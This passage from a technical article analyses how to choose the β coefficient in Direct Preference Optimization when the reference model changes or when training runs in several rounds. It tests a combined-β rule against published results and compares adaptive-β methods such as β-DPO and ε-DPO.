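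The derivation assumes that both rounds reach their optimum, that both learn the same finite reward, and that the guide was trained with $\pi_0$ as the reference. Real runs stop before reaching the optimum, and labels that always favour one response violate the second assumption because they imply an infinite reward gap. A guide trained with SimPO violates the third, because SimPO has no reference.

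### Testing the rule

Liu and colleagues' run with a DPO-trained reference partly tests the rule. They trained the reference at a β of 0.01, then tried five values of β in the second round. The combined values below are calculated from the rule.

| β in the second round | Combined β | Score | Score of a single round at about that β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0100 | 15.20 | 16.25 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 16.75 | 16.25 |
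| 0.1 | 0.0091 | 14.99 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 15.07 | 12.36 |
| 0.005 | 0.0033 | 14.80 | – |

In the first two rows, the rule predicts almost no change from the guide's 16.24, and both scores are close enough to fit. These scores differ by 1.6 points even though their combined values of β differ by about 1%, which shows how noisy the sweep is. The other four scores in the column are within 0.4 points of one another, so the peak at 1 could be chance. This sweep is therefore weak evidence that a DPO-trained reference needs a larger β.

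In the fourth row, the rule predicts a fall to about 12.4. The score fell only to 15.07, and the 2.7-point difference is slightly more than chance would usually produce. Two rounds at 0.01 seem to have done less harm than one at 0.005. The second round may have stopped well short of its optimum. It also gave less weight at the start to pairs whose margins the guide had lowered, which may have kept some bad labels from doing damage.

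The same arithmetic applies to the four runs in which Pan and colleagues used a DPO guide.

| Initial policy | Combined β | Nearest values Pan and colleagues tried with ordinary DPO | Pre-DPO's gain over the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 0.0045 | 0.005 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.025 | 0.01 and 0.05 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.0049 | 0.005 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.0083 | 0.005 and 0.01 | 1.1 |

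Pan and colleagues did not run the obvious control, ordinary DPO at each of these combined β values. For three of the four models, it would probably change little. The combined β for the Qwen base model is only 2% below the β that produced the guide, and such a small change is unlikely to add 2.6 points in a single run. If the gain is real, it must come from something the ideal theory leaves out, such as the pair weights.

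The instruction-tuned Llama had the largest gain, but it is also the least certain case. Its combined β is half the original and falls between the tested values of 0.01 and 0.05, where ordinary DPO might have done better than at either value. One extra run of ordinary DPO at 0.025 would test this.

A developer could also check the rule without training anything. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) shows how to obtain the ideal policy for a smaller β from a trained policy and its SFT model:

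$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\left[\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]^{\lambda}.$$

The developer multiplies the trained model's raw token scores by λ and the SFT model's scores by 1 − λ, adds them, and generates text from the result. This is approximate because it normalises each token's probabilities separately. Setting λ to $1 + \beta_1/\beta_2$ imitates a second round, which gives 2 for the instruction-tuned Llama and about 1.03 for the Qwen base model. If the mixture scored as well as the Pre-DPO policy, the second round would have done nothing beyond lowering β.

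The rule also gives a fairer baseline for training in several rounds. Xiong and colleagues ran three rounds with a renewed reference, which is equivalent to using about a third of the original β with a fixed reference. Their fixed-reference run would therefore be a closer match at a third of its β, although the equivalence is inexact because each round used new problems.

### When a stronger reference needs a larger β

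The combined-β rule doesn't cover external references, which other developers trained on other data. The earlier example with three responses shows what the best β depends on in that case. Only A is good, but the learned reward is 1 for A, 0 for B and, wrongly, 1.2 for C. If the reference gives B and C probabilities of $p_B$ and $p_C$, the β that makes A most likely is

$$\beta_{\text{best}} = \frac{1.2}{\ln\left(5\,p_B/p_C\right)}.$$

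This formula does not include the reference's probability for A, which measures the reference's strength here. Both references in the earlier example made B twice as likely as C, so the best β was about 0.5 for each, although one was much stronger.

Now take a reference that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. It is as strong as the stronger of the previous two, but it has partly learned to avoid B but not C. The best β rises to 1.3, and training with it raises the probability of A from 0.40 to 0.42. At the old β of about 0.5, training would lower it to 0.39, making the policy worse than its reference.

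A reference needs a larger β when it has already corrected the faults that the learned reward can detect, so that the faults that remain are mainly ones the reward misjudges. A guiding reference trained on the same labels is an obvious case. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 may be another, if its earlier training taught it much of what GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback reward. But the best run with this reference may simply have imitated it.

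### Comparing references at a single β

Comparing reference models at a fixed β can be badly misleading. The table shows how many points Mistral gained or lost with each of Liu and colleagues' alternative references, relative to self-reference.

| Reference | Both at β = 0.1 | Both at β = 0.01 | Both at β = 0.005 | Each at its best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-trained copy | +1.0 | −1.2 | +2.4 | +0.5 |
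| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +5.6 | +0.9 | +3.0 | +4.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | −3.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.9 |

At a β of 0.01, the Mistral reference seems to help very little. At 0.1, it appears to add 5.6 points, but some of that gain comes from a poorly tuned baseline. The DPO-trained copy seems to hurt results at one β and clearly improve them at another, but it makes almost no difference when β is tuned.

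A developer who changes the reference should therefore retune β, trying larger values first. The best β for Pan and colleagues' guides was between 1 and 40 times the self-reference value, and Liu and colleagues' best for Mistral was 100 times higher. The search can reasonably start with values a factor of ten apart, then use finer steps around the best result. It should also include the old value, because the Llama 3 reference worked best for Mistral at the same β as self-reference. If the best result falls at the end of the range, the range should be extended. The self-reference baseline should be tuned over as many values of β as the new reference, or the extra search alone could produce a small gain.

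### Letting β vary during training

Several methods adjust β automatically, which might seem to make this search unnecessary. Wu and colleagues change it from batch to batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + a\,(M - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0.$$

$M$ is the batch's average gap in implicit reward between chosen and rejected responses, $M_0$ is a running average of that gap, and $a$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Batches with large gaps get a larger β. The method also drops a fifth of the pairs and tends to keep those with typical gaps. It raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 40.4 to 43.4 and that of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 21.0 to 23.6. In the dialogue experiments, much of the gain came from dropping pairs. For the smallest Pythia model, the full method added 4.0 points, while filtering alone added 2.8 and changing β alone added 1.0.

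This formula would not give the right β for a new reference. If every reference margin rose by the same amount, $M$ and $M_0$ would soon both have fallen by the same amount, and β would return to $\beta_0$, which the developer still has to choose.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) sets β separately for each pair. Its method, ε-DPO, mixes the token scores of the policy and the reference, as already described, to estimate the policy margins that a slightly smaller and a slightly larger β would have produced. The pair gets the smaller β if the margin grows steadily as β falls, and the larger one if it grows steadily as β rises. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

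The two methods adjust β in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues raise β for pairs with large gaps in implicit reward, while Lee and colleagues found that their rule raises it for pairs with small gaps. Wu and colleagues also tried setting β separately for each pair, and in a dataset with 40% wide-gap pairs the win rate fell from 29.2% to 16.8%. Lee and colleagues suspect that it fell because raising β for wide-gap pairs gives little weight to the pairs that confuse the model.

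ε-DPO scored 46.4 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 40.3 for DPO and about 43 for both β-DPO and TR-DPO. On Mistral-7B-Instruct it scored 35.6, against 26.8 for DPO. But Lee and colleagues took their baselines from other papers, and published scores for ordinary DPO on that Mistral model range from 21.0 to the 35.1 that Yuan and colleagues reported. The differences between laboratories are larger than any gain from adapting β.

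Lee and colleagues also compared the methods at equal distance from the reference, training Gemma-2-2B at four values of β between 0.01 and 0.5. ε-DPO reached a higher win rate than DPO. TR-DPO moved further from the reference, but its win rate was lower than ε-DPO's at the same distance. This weakens Gorbatovski and colleagues' case for renewing the reference, although the win rates came from a small ranking model.

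Other recent methods use more than one coefficient:

- *Se-DPO* (2026) gives each token position its own β. This could in principle protect the end-of-sequence token, which a single β for the whole response does not.
- *AdaDPO* (2026) gives the chosen and rejected responses different values, so that the loss pushes equally hard on both probabilities. The reference then no longer enters the loss through its margin alone, because its two log-probabilities have different multipliers.
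- *MixDPO* (2026) treats β as a random quantity that varies across preferences, to reflect how strongly people hold them.
- *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps β fixed as the scale that converts log-ratios into rewards, and uses a separate coefficient to control the margin that a strong preference should produce.

Of these methods, ε-DPO comes closest to retuning β when the reference changes. If we ignore its token-by-token normalisation, it lowers β on pairs where the policy margin is above the reference margin and raises β where it is below. With a guide as the reference, the policy margin starts below the guide's on most pairs, so β should rise at first. If this were true of every pair and ε were 0.01, β would grow 2.7-fold in 100 steps. β would fall again once the policy's margins exceeded the guide's.

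Lee and colleagues start the policy as a copy of the reference, so their experiments don't test this. Running ε-DPO from several starting values of β with one of Pan and colleagues' guides would show whether β settles near the values Pan and colleagues found in their search.
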